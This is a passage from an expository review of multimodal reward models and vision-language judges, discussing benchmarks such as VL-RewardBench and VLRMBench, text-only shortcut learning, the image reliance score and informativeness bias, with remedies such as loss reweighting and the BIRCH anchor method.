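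If a model orders each pair correctly 80% of the time, independently, it orders all three pairs in an example correctly only 51% of the time. The stricter measure, which requires every pair to be correct, is therefore closer to what Best-of-N selection requires.

Faithfulness affects the overall ranking, but neither measure isolates it, so a model could score high by judging helpfulness well. When good answers tied, annotators added deliberate errors to create a worse version. The resulting pairs resemble the altered captions of FOIL and are the most direct test of false content, but the two measures combine them with all the other pairs.

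The benchmark is also too small for narrow leads to mean much. At 80% accuracy on 170 independent pairs, sampling error alone would give a margin of about 6 percentage points either way, and the true margin is probably wider because pairs from the same example are not independent.

When Zhang and colleagues trained a scoring layer directly on the pairs, ACC+ stayed around 50%. Training the model to write a critique first improved ACC+ by 17%, but only when a language model had expanded the annotators' brief notes into fuller critiques. When the model received the human annotations at test time, both measures reached about 90%. This suggests that the model had more trouble noticing errors than scoring answers once the errors were pointed out. However, an annotator's note often reveals which answer is better, so the scoring layer may not have needed the image.

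### Invented objects inside a solution

Ruan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) objected that existing vision-language benchmarks only tested the choice between two answers. Their benchmark, *VLRMBench*, has 12,634 questions in 12 tasks, and most of the tasks require judging each step of a solution.

The researchers began with 16,550 questions from eight datasets on mathematics, visual illusions and hallucination, and comparisons of several images. They dropped the questions that Qwen2-VL-7B answered correctly without the image, then those it answered correctly with the image, which they considered too easy. This left 6,715. QVQ-72B-Preview, a larger model that writes long reasoning, attempted these, and GPT-4o divided its correct solutions into steps. After further filtering and a review by three PhD volunteers, 1,000 solutions remained.

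GPT-4o then damaged these solutions in controlled ways. Two of the tasks test for hallucinated content:

- Existential hallucination (946 questions) inserts an object or person that is not in the image, or leaves out one that matters.
- Attribute hallucination (944 questions) gives an object the wrong size, colour, shape or other property.

The judge returns a 0 or 1 for every step, with 1 marking an error. The score combines the F1 for correct steps and the F1 for faulty ones, and gives each the weight of the other's share:

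$$F1 = \frac{N_{\text{faulty}}}{N}\,F1_{\text{correct}} + \frac{N_{\text{correct}}}{N}\,F1_{\text{faulty}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps. In a solution with 12 correct steps and 3 faulty ones, performance on the faulty steps counts for 80% of the score.

The table compares the two hallucination tasks with three others from the same benchmark. "General error" means that GPT-4o inserted mistakes of any kind, and "numerical error" means wrong figures or symbols. The "confident wording" task uses the same errors as the general task but adds phrases such as "without a doubt" to the faulty steps.

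| Judge | General error | Confident wording | Numerical error | Invented or missing object | Wrong attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 models under 10B | 37.4 | 30.6 | 35.6 | 22.8 | 23.3 |
| Average of 6 models over 40B | 53.8 | 52.9 | 51.3 | 44.7 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.8 | 70.4 | 72.4 | 64.6 | 59.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.8 | 65.7 | 63.4 | 63.9 | 62.8 |

The confident-wording task is the cleanest probe among these benchmarks because it keeps the same error as the general task and changes only the tone. Small models lost 6.8 points to confident wording, while large ones lost only 0.9 on average, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 5.1. Large models still scored 9.1 points lower on invented or missing objects than on general errors, and 13.7 points lower on wrong attributes. Ruan and colleagues say that both confident wording and hallucinations mislead judges of every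 size, but their averages suggest that larger models largely overcome confident wording but not hallucinations.

The hallucination scores don't show that a judge used the image, because part of the score could come from checking whether the steps agree with one another. For example, if step 4 mentions a red cube and steps 2 and 7 describe the same cube as blue, the contradiction is visible in the text. The first filter ensured that a small model could not answer the original question without the image, but nobody checked whether a judge could find the inserted error without it.

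Ruan and colleagues also found that answer order strongly affected the scoring of two solutions to the same problem. Llama-3.2-11B scored the better solution higher 52.8% of the time when that solution came first and 8.4% when it came second.

### How scores moved after launch

VL-RewardBench gives the clearest record of progress because later papers report the same three groups. *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compiles results for general models and for models trained as reward models. The figures are again accuracy in percent.

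| Model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Mean of the three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 50.8 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 64.5 |
| InternVL3-78B | 67.8 | 52.5 | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.4 | 42.0 | 63.0 | 49.5 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward (7B) | 80.3 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 68.6 |
| Skywork-VL Reward (7B) | 66.0 | 80.0 | 61.0 | 69.0 |

The two trained reward models have higher mean scores than the much larger general models. Their gains are in the general and hallucination categories, while their reasoning scores have hardly changed. No model in the full comparison beat the 70.5% that GPT-4o scored on reasoning at launch.

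Small differences between these figures are weak evidence that one model is better than another. The IXC-2.5-Reward numbers come from a rerun by the Skywork researchers. The paper that introduced the model, *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025), reports a mean of 70.0%, which would put the model ahead of Skywork-VL Reward.

Skywork-VL Reward started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the two rows show what reward training changed. Hallucination accuracy rose by 38 points and general accuracy by 22.6, while reasoning accuracy fell by 2. The researchers froze the visual encoder, which turns the image into numbers, so the improvement did not come from a better encoder. The rest of the model may have learned to make better use of the visual information it already received, or it may have learned how rejected answers tend to be worded. The second explanation is harder to rule out because one of Skywork-VL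 Reward's training sets, RLAIF-V, is also a source of VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs.

Other trained models show the same uneven pattern. Li and colleagues used VL-RewardBench to test two versions of LLaVA-Critic, a LLaVA-OneVision-7B model trained to evaluate answers. The version that scores each answer separately reached 52.9%, 14.7 points above the untrained model, and the version that compares two answers directly reached 47.4%. Separate scoring was 9.1 points better on hallucination, but direct comparison was better on reasoning.

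By September 2025, Zhang and colleagues were evaluating BaseReward on VL-RewardBench, Multimodal RewardBench and MM-RLHF-RewardBench together. Their specialised reasoning judge scored 85.7% on the hallucination pairs. Less than a year earlier, those pairs had been difficult for most models, and the best score at launch was 72.5%.

### Judging pictures as well as text

Multimodal RewardBench 2, published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, added answers that contain images. Its tasks include generating a picture from a description, editing a picture and writing replies that mix text with pictures. The best judge scored roughly 75% to 80%, compared with over 90% for people.

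These figures aren't comparable with the 72% on the first Multimodal RewardBench because the tasks are different. In an editing task, the false content may be in the picture, for example when an editor asked to recolour a car also removes a pedestrian. A judge has to compare two images against an instruction, and a check for invented claims in text doesn't test this. The human result shows that unclear labels don't fully explain the gap.

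### What a correct verdict leaves open

To some degree, all these collections let a judge pick the preferred answer without looking at the image. One sample item in Multimodal RewardBench asks how many directions a car at a traffic light could take when the light turns green. The preferred answer says three, lists them, and cites a sign between the signals with arrows pointing straight ahead, left and right. The rejected answer says only that there are two. A judge could pick the preferred answer by reading the sign, or just because it favors answers with explanations.

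Such pairs are common because a strong model's answers tend to be both more accurate and better written than a weak model's, and because annotators who penalise omissions will favour detail. Benchmark designers have tried to control for length. In VL-RewardBench, the difference in word count between preferred and rejected answers centres on zero, so always choosing the longer answer shouldn't help much. But two answers of equal length can still differ in fluency, apparent specificity and quality of explanation.

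*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) argues that earlier benchmarks sort items by type of task and so miss the abilities that judging requires. Its benchmark, M-JudgeBench, has separate tasks for avoiding length bias and for finding errors in reasoning. In April 2026, Zou and colleagues made the broader complaint that existing benchmarks had still not critically examined how reliably these judges behave.

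A simple model shows why accuracy alone can't settle the matter. Suppose a judge decides a share $a$ of pairs correctly from the image and otherwise picks the more fluent or detailed answer, which is the correct one in a share $q$ of those pairs. Its accuracy is

$$\text{Acc} = a + (1-a)\,q$$

If the judge scores 85%, it used the image on half the pairs if $q$ is 0.7, but on only a quarter if $q$ is 0.8. The benchmarks report the accuracy but not $q$.

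Early data from Chen and colleagues suggest that when people prefer one of two answers, a judge can often identify it from the text alone. On a 10% sample of their benchmark, GPT-4V without images agreed with people on 86.8% of pairs, excluding ties, compared with 77.3% with images on the full set. The samples differ, however, and with ties included, its accuracy was lower without images (49.1%) than with them (63.6%).

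## Reward models that learn from the text alone (2025)

GPT-4V, a general model working from a prompt, could often pick the preferred answer without the images. A model trained on preference pairs may be more prone to rely on wording, because using any pattern that predicts the labels lowers its training loss. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, March 2025) tested trained reward models for text-only shortcuts, or "unimodal spurious correlations", which are patterns in the wording that predict the label in the training data but fail elsewhere.

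### Removing the images

The team built scalar reward models from InternVL2-8B, a vision-language model, with one linear layer as the output head. They froze the visual encoder and trained the rest for one pass over the data. They trained each reward model on one of three datasets. Within each dataset, the training and test sets shared no images.

| Collection | Training prompts | Test prompts | Source of the labels |
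|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 79,258 | 1,000 | GPT-4V compares four answers |
| POVID | 16,336 | 400 | Inserted errors make the rejected answer |
| RLHF-V | 5,265 | 400 | People correct a model's errors |

The first diagnostic setting, text-only training, deletes the image from every training pair, so the reward model minimises the usual pairwise loss using only the prompt and answers. If it does well on held-out pairs, the wording in that collection is enough to predict most labels. The second setting, text-only testing, deletes the images only at test time, which can show whether a model trained with images also learned to work from the wording. Combining the two settings gives four results for each collection, shown here as percentage accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source.

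| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

Removing the images from both training and testing lowered scores by 1.2 points on average, and removing them only from testing lowered scores by 2.8. The second result matters most for ordinary multimodal reward models, because their training did not force them to rely on text.

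### From one collection to another

Accuracy fell sharply when the same models, with images in both stages, judged pairs from a different collection.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

The average was 91.4% on familiar sources and 68.1% on unfamiliar ones. The POVID model scored perfectly on its own test set but did no better than guessing on RLHF-V. The text-only models also transferred poorly.

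The size of the training set explains little of this. A model trained on only 3,000 VLFeedback prompts still averaged 78.8% on the other two collections, compared with 79.3% for one trained on all 79,000. However, each VLFeedback prompt has four answers, which form up to six pairs, so the 3,000 prompts could still provide as many as 18,000 comparisons.

Some of the drop may come from differences in what the labels mean. Li, Wen and colleagues assume that all three collections share the aim of faithful and helpful answers. But GPT-4V's overall preference and a person's correction of a factual error reflect different standards, so a reward model could learn one well and still disagree with the other.

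### Why a held-out test misses the shortcut

In an invented example, an editor creates the rejected answers in collection A by adding false details, and in 95 of 100 pairs the rejected answer contains a remark the question did not call for. In collection B, annotators prefer complete answers, so the extra remark is in the rejected answer in only 35 of 100 pairs and in the preferred answer in the other 65. A reward model that only penalises extra remarks scores 95% on A and 35% on B.

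Suppose another model checks the answers against the image, makes some mistakes, and scores 80% on both. Training on A favours the first model. A held-out test on new pairs from A also favours it, because the same editor wrote them, so the test doesn't reveal the problem.

The link between length and preference also reverses between the real datasets. The preferred answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback's and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. Ignoring ties, always choosing the shorter answer would be right on 68.5% of the POVID pairs but 32.2% of the RLHF-V pairs.

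Length explains only part of the text-only models' accuracy, which fell only a little when the researchers balanced the test sets so that preferred and rejected answers were equally often the longer one. In POVID, the inserted errors often add descriptions unrelated to the question, and the models seem to have learned to give answers containing them lower scores. The paper gives one example in which small changes to both answers made the standard model and the text-only model fail to score the better answer higher. A single hand-made case is weak evidence, but it fits the transfer results.

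### When the text-only model is wrong

To connect the poor transfer to text shortcuts, Li, Wen and colleagues used a text-only model to divide each unfamiliar test set into the pairs it judged correctly and the pairs it got wrong. They then compared the standard model's accuracy on the two parts:

$$\text{SFD} = \text{Acc}(\text{text-only model right}) - \text{Acc}(\text{text-only model wrong})$$

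They call this Shortcut-Failure Degradation. It would be 100 points if the standard model always gave the same verdict as the text-only model, and about 0 if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. Across the six transfers it ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5, so the standard models were much less accurate where the text-only models failed.

Some of that gap may come from pairs that are unusually hard or wrongly labelled, rather than from shortcuts. Both models would probably fail on some of these pairs, because they start from the same weights and learn from the same labels. Comparing two models that both trained with images would show how much of the gap comes from these shared failures.

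### Weighting the pairs where wording fails

SugarCrepe had removed text cues by discarding caption pairs. The remedy in *The Devil Is in the Details* keeps every pair and changes how much each one counts. It trains two copies of the same starting model side by side, a main model that receives the images and a text-only model that does not. For each training pair $i$, the method proceeds as follows:

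1. Compute the main model's loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ and the text-only model's loss $\mathcal{L}_{t,i}$.
2. Calculate the pair's weight, called the Shortcut-Failure Coefficient:

$$\text{SFC}_i = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{t,i}}{\mathcal{L}_i + \mathcal{L}_{t,i}}$$

3. Train the main model on $\text{SFC}_i \cdot \mathcal{L}_i$, treating the weight as a fixed number so that the model can't lower its loss by manipulating the weight.
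4. Discard the text-only model when training ends, which leaves a reward model that costs no more to run than before.

In an invented example with two pairs, the main model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher in each, for a loss of 0.31 per pair. The text-only model scores the preferred answer 3 points higher in the first pair, so its loss is 0.05 and the pair's weight is 0.13. In the second pair, it scores the preferred answer 1 point lower, so its loss is 1.31 and the pair's weight is 0.81, about six times that of the first.

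The weight has the same form as one in *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020), a method for image classifiers. The method trains one classifier to exaggerate whatever it learns first, and trains a second with more weight on the images that the first gets wrong. In one test, where 99.5% of the training digits had a colour that matched the digit, the method raised accuracy on digits without this link from 35.3% to 63.4%. Removing the image is a more targeted way to build the biased model, but it works only if the unwanted cue is in the text.

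The formula can also suppress useful text signals. If the text-only model has a low loss on a pair, the main model learns little from that pair, even when it gets the pair badly wrong. With a text-only loss of 0.05 and a main-model loss of 2, the weight is only 0.02. Some of these pairs may contain an answer that is off topic or incoherent, which a reward model should penalise with or without an image. In the BaseReward experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that text-only preference data helped multimodal reward models, so at least part of what a model learns from text is worth keeping.

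### Gains in transfer and selection

With the new weights, average accuracy on unfamiliar collections rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Shortcut-Failure Degradation decreased in all six transfers. The 2B and 4B versions of InternVL2 gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar data, compared with 10.4 for the 8B model.

The team also tested Best-of-N selection on three benchmarks. For each question, InternVL2-8B generated 64 answers, a reward model chose one, and GPT-4o scored it. MM-Vet covers a range of visual skills, LLaVA-Bench tests general helpfulness, and MMHal-V is MMHal-Bench with the image supplied to the grader.

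| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Reweighting helped in all nine comparisons. It also eliminated the cases where selection had lowered scores, such as the drop in MM-Vet score from 43.4 to 39.9 with the standard RLHF-V model. The gains on hallucination were less impressive, at 0.04 and 0.06 points for two of the three collections on a test with only 96 questions. The clearest improvements were in general helpfulness, where GPT-4o's bias toward certain kinds of answers may have influenced the scores.

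### Did the models ignore the image?

High accuracy without an image shows that the wording was enough to judge those pairs, but not that the model ignores the image when it has one. On VLFeedback, the image-trained model was right 87.1% of the time with images and 82.5% without, so removing them could have changed its verdict on anywhere from 4.6% to 30.4% of pairs. On POVID, where it was right every time with images, removing them changed only about 1.2% of verdicts. Even when the verdict stays the same, the model may still have used the image, because the image and the wording may favour the same answer.

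Researchers had already studied this problem in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence supports a second, contradicts it or does neither. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) showed that on several datasets, a model given only the second sentence could beat always guessing the most common label. Many readers took such results to mean that models given both sentences were not reasoning about the first one either.

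Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models ignore context when the target sentence contains strong cues to the label. They took 600 examples that simpler models had answered correctly, most likely by using those cues, and edited the context so that the correct label changed while the target sentence stayed the same. A model trained on the original data scored at least 75% on every type of label change except one, where it scored 42%. It had learned to use the context despite the cues. The equivalent test for a reward model would be to edit the photograph so that the correct judgment changes while the text stays the same.

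Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, object to both kinds of diagnostic used on the reward models. A model trained on part of the input is a different model from the one under study, so its score describes the dataset. A full model tested on part of the input may behave differently because it never saw that format in training. For the reward models, an unfamiliar format would most likely lower accuracy, so the small drop is good evidence that they had learned the text cues. It doesn't show what they do when the image is present.

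Elazar and colleagues replaced part of each input with the same part from another example, rather than deleting it, and counted how often the prediction changed. On a visual question-answering dataset, the BLIP model changed its answer 65.1% of the time after an image swap and 89.6% after a question swap. On NLVR2, a task about pairs of photographs, both figures were about 96%. A high score from partial input did not reliably predict that a model given the full input would ignore the rest. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, a model given only the questions scored 98.5%, yet the full models changed nearly all their answers when the passage changed.

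Li, Wen and colleagues offer evidence beyond the deletion tests. The standard and text-only models tend to give similar scores, and both transfer poorly. The strongest evidence comes from their remedy, which gives less weight to pairs that can be judged from the text alone and improved transfer by 10 points. Emphasizing difficult pairs might help for other reasons too, but the gain would be surprising if text shortcuts hardly mattered.

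Another of their experiments suggests that the models used the images to some extent. Splitting each image into more pieces, which gives the model finer visual detail, generally improved transfer for the models trained on POVID and RLHF-V, although going from 6 pieces to 12 barely reduced Shortcut-Failure Degradation. Finer detail should not help a model that ignores the image. The reward models probably still relied too heavily on the wording to work well on new data. Determining how much they used the images would require a more direct measure, such as the image reliance score that researchers applied to prompted judges in April 2026.

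### Shortcuts that a text-only model can't find

The remedy also requires that the text-only model can learn the shortcut. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed that some shortcuts depend on parts of both inputs. When a model that saw only the second sentence was also given the last noun of the first, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. With images, a model might match the general topic of an answer to the photograph without checking any details.

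In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026), Li, Fan and colleagues trained a small linear layer on top of a frozen vision-language model to prefer an image's own caption to one from another image. Since both captions came from the same pool, the text alone gave little indication of which was correct. The layer reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse on Multimodal RewardBench than the same model without this training. Changing one fact in the correct caption, such as a fence's color from red to blue, produced much better training pairs.

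The same researchers also trained a layer to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images. The layer scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, and picked the more hallucinated caption in every Best-of-N test. The two kinds of caption differed in authorship, length and style as well as accuracy, so it could learn to separate them by style.

*DT2IT-MRM* (2026) tries to remove writing-style biases from the preference data. It reports that a model trained on 50,000 MM-RLHF comparisons scored 94.7% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, which comes from the same collection, but only 51.2% on VL-RewardBench. VL-RewardBench is harder by design, so shortcuts may not explain the whole gap. In another experiment, adding about 470,000 uncurated pairs to the training data raised accuracy on MM-RLHF-RewardBench from 84.7% to 92.9% but lowered it on Multimodal RewardBench from 79.3% to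 74.2%. With curated pairs instead, accuracy rose to 89.4% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench and stayed at 79.3% on Multimodal RewardBench.

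## Detailed answers that contradict the image (April 2026)

The reward models in the March 2025 experiments had learned text shortcuts from the preference pairs they trained on. Zou and colleagues found that judges that work from a prompt mostly don't rely more on the image, even though they weren't trained on those pairs. They ran general vision-language models on 7,756 pairs from MLLM-as-a-Judge and 1,247 from VL-RewardBench, and concluded that the judges tend to pick whichever answer gives more detail.

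### The image reliance score

The image reliance score is the difference between a judge's accuracy with the image and its accuracy on the same pairs without it:

$$\text{IRS} = \text{Acc}(\text{with image}) - \text{Acc}(\text{without image})$$

The second term is the blind baseline. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points.

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, without image | With | IRS | VL-RewardBench, without image | With | IRS |
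|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.46 | 66.45 | 0.99 | 57.92 | 61.12 | 3.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.94 | 66.92 | 1.98 | 53.71 | 56.25 | 2.54 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 62.46 | 65.28 | 2.82 | 55.44 | 59.46 | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.32 | 56.21 | 2.89 | 42.63 | 44.76 | 2.13 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.96 | 58.95 | −1.01 | 46.31 | 48.83 | 2.52 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.48 | 65.35 | −0.13 | 54.13 | 56.01 | 1.88 |

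The image added less than 5 points on VL-RewardBench and less than 3 on MLLM-as-a-Judge, where two LLaVA models did slightly better without it. Chen and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2024. GPT-4V's accuracy on pairs without ties was 87.8% with a detailed written description, only 1 point higher than with neither image nor description. The gain amounts to a few verdicts in a sample of about 425 pairs.

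The score can't support Zou and colleagues' description of the judges as "nearly blind to images". As in the earlier deletion tests, it measures only a net effect. GPT-4o's two accuracies on MLLM-as-a-Judge are consistent with the image changing anywhere from 1% to 68% of its verdicts. Small scores are also noisy. If the image changed 20% of verdicts, sampling error alone would give a margin of error of about 1 point on MLLM-as-a-Judge and 2.5 points on VL-RewardBench, so the true values of several scores could easily be zero.

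### Informativeness bias

The researchers use "informativeness" to mean how much an answer offers beyond the shortest adequate reply, such as background facts or an explanation. To label it, they gave GPT-4o the question and both answers, without the image, and asked which answer was more informative. They instructed it to consider helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail, to ignore factual correctness, and to choose one answer even when the two were close.

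As a check, people made the same choice from the text alone for 100 pairs from each benchmark. They agreed with GPT-4o on 91% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs and 94% of the VL-RewardBench pairs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.82 and 0.88. (With two equally likely options, 91% agreement gives $(0.91-0.5)/(1-0.5) = 0.82$.)

This is good agreement, but the label is somewhat broader than the definition because the prompt also counts conciseness (avoiding unnecessary detail) as part of informativeness. In practice, the "more informative" answer is probably close to the one that looks better to a reader who can't see the picture. GPT-4o was also one of the judges under test, and its verdicts may match its own informativeness labels especially closely. That can't explain the whole result, because LLaVA-1.6-34B showed a slightly larger bias.

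Informativeness bias compares a judge's accuracy on two groups of pairs:

$$\text{IB} = \text{Acc}(\text{people prefer the more informative answer}) - \text{Acc}(\text{people prefer the less informative answer})$$

Pairs in which people preferred the less informative answer are called "misleading pairs" below, since a judge that follows detail gets them wrong. Zou and colleagues assume that people chose the plainer answer in these pairs because it was more correct. A judge that is equally accurate on both groups has a bias of zero. The results for MLLM-as-a-Judge were:

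| Judge | All pairs | People prefer more informative | Misleading pairs | Informativeness bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 32.9 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3 | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 | 26.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 | 80.4 | 33.3 | 47.1 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 9.9 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 59.2 | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 | 19.3 |

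All five judges did worse than guessing on the misleading pairs. Phi-4-Multimodal, the judge that preferred the silver laptop, had the smallest bias.

### How the mix of pairs sets the score

Misleading pairs make up 32% of MLLM-as-a-Judge. If $A$ is a judge's accuracy on the other pairs and $m$ is the share of misleading ones, its overall accuracy is

$$\text{Acc} = A - m \cdot \text{IB}$$

For GPT-4o, $66.45 = A - 0.32 \times 59.0$, so $A$, its accuracy on the pairs that aren't misleading, is about 85%, and its accuracy on the misleading pairs is about 26%, which matches the table. With equal numbers of both kinds, the formula gives an overall accuracy of about 56%. When Zou and colleagues balanced the groups by discarding pairs at random, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%. By the same formula, GPT-4o would do no better than guessing once 60% of the pairs were misleading.

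They regard the balanced result as the better guide to real performance, but that depends on how people use the judge. The original mix gives a more natural estimate for ordinary answers like those in the benchmark. The balanced set is more relevant when a policy has started to add details that the image doesn't support. The mix also affects comparisons between judges: GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are almost level on the original benchmark, but Gemini leads by about 60% to 56% when their scores are calculated with balanced groups.

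A judge that always chose the more informative answer would have an informativeness bias of 100 points and score about 68% on the original benchmark. None of the eight judges in the paper scored that high with the standard prompt (the best was Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 67.6%). So when a judge can't make out the relevant part of the image, the more detailed answer is a good guess. Part of the measured bias may come from such guesses rather than from an excessive preference for detail.

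The standard judging prompt may also contribute, because it lists five criteria (accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail) and only accuracy requires the image. A model that gave the five similar weight could easily rate an answer highly despite one false claim if the answer did well on the other four.

### Where the image helps

The image mattered more on misleading pairs than on other pairs for every judge on both benchmarks. Removing the image also increased informativeness bias by up to 18.6 points. Zou and colleagues argue that detail draws the judge's attention away from the image. The results fit that explanation, but they would also fit a judge that falls back on detail when it has no other information.

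These results also show that a small image reliance score can hide larger effects. Suppose a judge has an image reliance score of 1 point on MLLM-as-a-Judge, and removing the image raises its bias by the full 18.6 points. The image must then raise the judge's accuracy on misleading pairs by about 13.6 points and lower it on the rest by about 5. Such a judge would be using the image quite a lot, but would lose some overall accuracy by rejecting detailed answers that people had liked.

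### Detail and length

More informative answers are usually longer, so a preference for detail could just be the familiar preference for length. Research on text-only judges had begun to separate the two. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) divide the quality a judge perceives into "desirability", which includes correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information in the answer.

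With GPT-4 as the judge, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. But repeating an answer three times, which made it longer without adding information, reduced its win rate. Hu and colleagues concluded that length matters mainly because longer answers tend to contain more information.

Zou and colleagues measured length bias as a judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer answer minus its accuracy on pairs where they preferred the shorter one. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, length bias was 10 to 31 points lower than informativeness bias for all five judges in the table above.

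The researchers then tried to remove the effect of length. GPT-4o padded the shorter answer in each pair with repetition or wordier phrasing to match the length of the longer one, under strict instructions to add no new information. They kept only pairs whose answers then differed by no more than five words in length. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o, from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 60.2 to 36.7 for LLaVA-1.6-34B. Across four judges and both benchmarks, the remaining bias ranged from 26 to 45.5 points.

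Length clearly does not explain the whole bias, but this control probably overstates the remainder. Padding makes an answer repetitive, and the experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that judges penalize repetition. The padded answer will usually be the less informative one, so padding makes judges more likely to reject it. That would lower accuracy on misleading pairs and raise it on the others, which would increase the measured bias. Pairs that matched in length without editing would give a cleaner comparison.

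Zou and colleagues go further and call informativeness bias the root cause of length bias. One of their reasons is that a method designed to reduce informativeness bias also cut GPT-4o's length bias from 32.9 to 20.3 points. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, though, the same method cut informativeness bias by 9.2 points and length bias by only 0.7, so reducing the former doesn't always reduce the latter by much.

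Length bias may be fading in newer text judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 of them on MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, and all scored below 0.011 on its measure of verbosity bias, though it warns against generalising from one prompt and one way of measuring length. Small vision-language judges are less consistent. In *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark on assistance for visually impaired people, three open models preferred the longer answer in 80.3%, 66.7% and 52.5% of the pairs that tested for length bias. The two papers' measures differ from each other and from the one above, and neither tests whether the judges still favour unsupported detail.

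### Do judges know the right answer?

The paper claims that judges choose wrong answers even to questions they answer correctly when asked directly. For example, one question asks for the name of a park that the photograph does not reveal. The judge preferred an answer with an invented name, supposedly inscribed on a bench, over a refusal to name the park. When asked the question directly, the judge answered that the name could not be determined.

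Zou and colleagues say that judges often answer correctly when asked directly, but they support this with individual cases and don't report how often it happens. With the black laptop, the judge never mentioned the colour error in its comparison, but in another case GPT-4o contradicted its own direct answer. Asked what was written at the top of the left page of an open book, it gave the correct title. As a judge, it rejected the answer with that title and said the title was on the right page, as the longer, incorrect answer claimed.

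In the book example, GPT-4o's explanation treated the false claim as a fact about the image, so it was not knowingly trading accuracy for detail. The longer answer may have changed how it read the picture. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) later tested a related effect by adding explanations while keeping the answers fixed.

As a rough test of how much the judge's own knowledge can help, another experiment had it answer the question first, then use that answer as a reference when comparing the two candidates. If the judge could usually answer correctly and the misleading candidate was merely throwing it off, this should have corrected many of its mistakes. But GPT-4o's accuracy on misleading pairs only rose from 26.3% to 31.8%, while accuracy on the other pairs fell from 85.3% to 80.7%. Overall accuracy dropped by 1.4 points.

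This doesn't show that the judge lacked the knowledge in the remaining cases, because a short reference often omits the details in dispute. Judges also sometimes rejected true details just because the reference didn't mention them. GPT-4o, for instance, marked down a correct description of where some street signs stood. Still, the small gain makes it unlikely that distraction explains most of the errors. An image caption had a similar weakness when used as the reference. In the park example, the caption didn't say whether a name was visible, so the judge still accepted the invented one.

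### Correcting the answers before comparing them

The proposed remedy, BIRCH (Balanced Informativeness and Correctness with a Truthful Anchor), builds a reference from the candidate answers so that it covers the same details. It works as follows:

1. The judge checks each answer against the image, corrects errors and removes unsupported claims, with a note on what it removed and why.
2. It merges the two corrected answers into one reference, called the anchor.
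3. In a separate request, it compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one.

In one example, an answer identifies an aircraft as a Boeing 747. The anchor replaces this with "a commercial airliner" and includes a note that the exact model can't be confirmed from the image. The judge can then compare the unsupported claim with this note. True details from either answer should remain in the anchor.

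BIRCH needs no extra training. It improved accuracy by 2.6 to 9.8 points for all eight judges on both benchmarks. The table gives results for MLLM-as-a-Judge.

| Judge | All pairs, standard | All pairs, BIRCH | Misleading pairs, standard | Misleading pairs, BIRCH | Bias, standard | Bias, BIRCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 75.8 | 26.3 | 45.3 | 59.0 | 44.8 |
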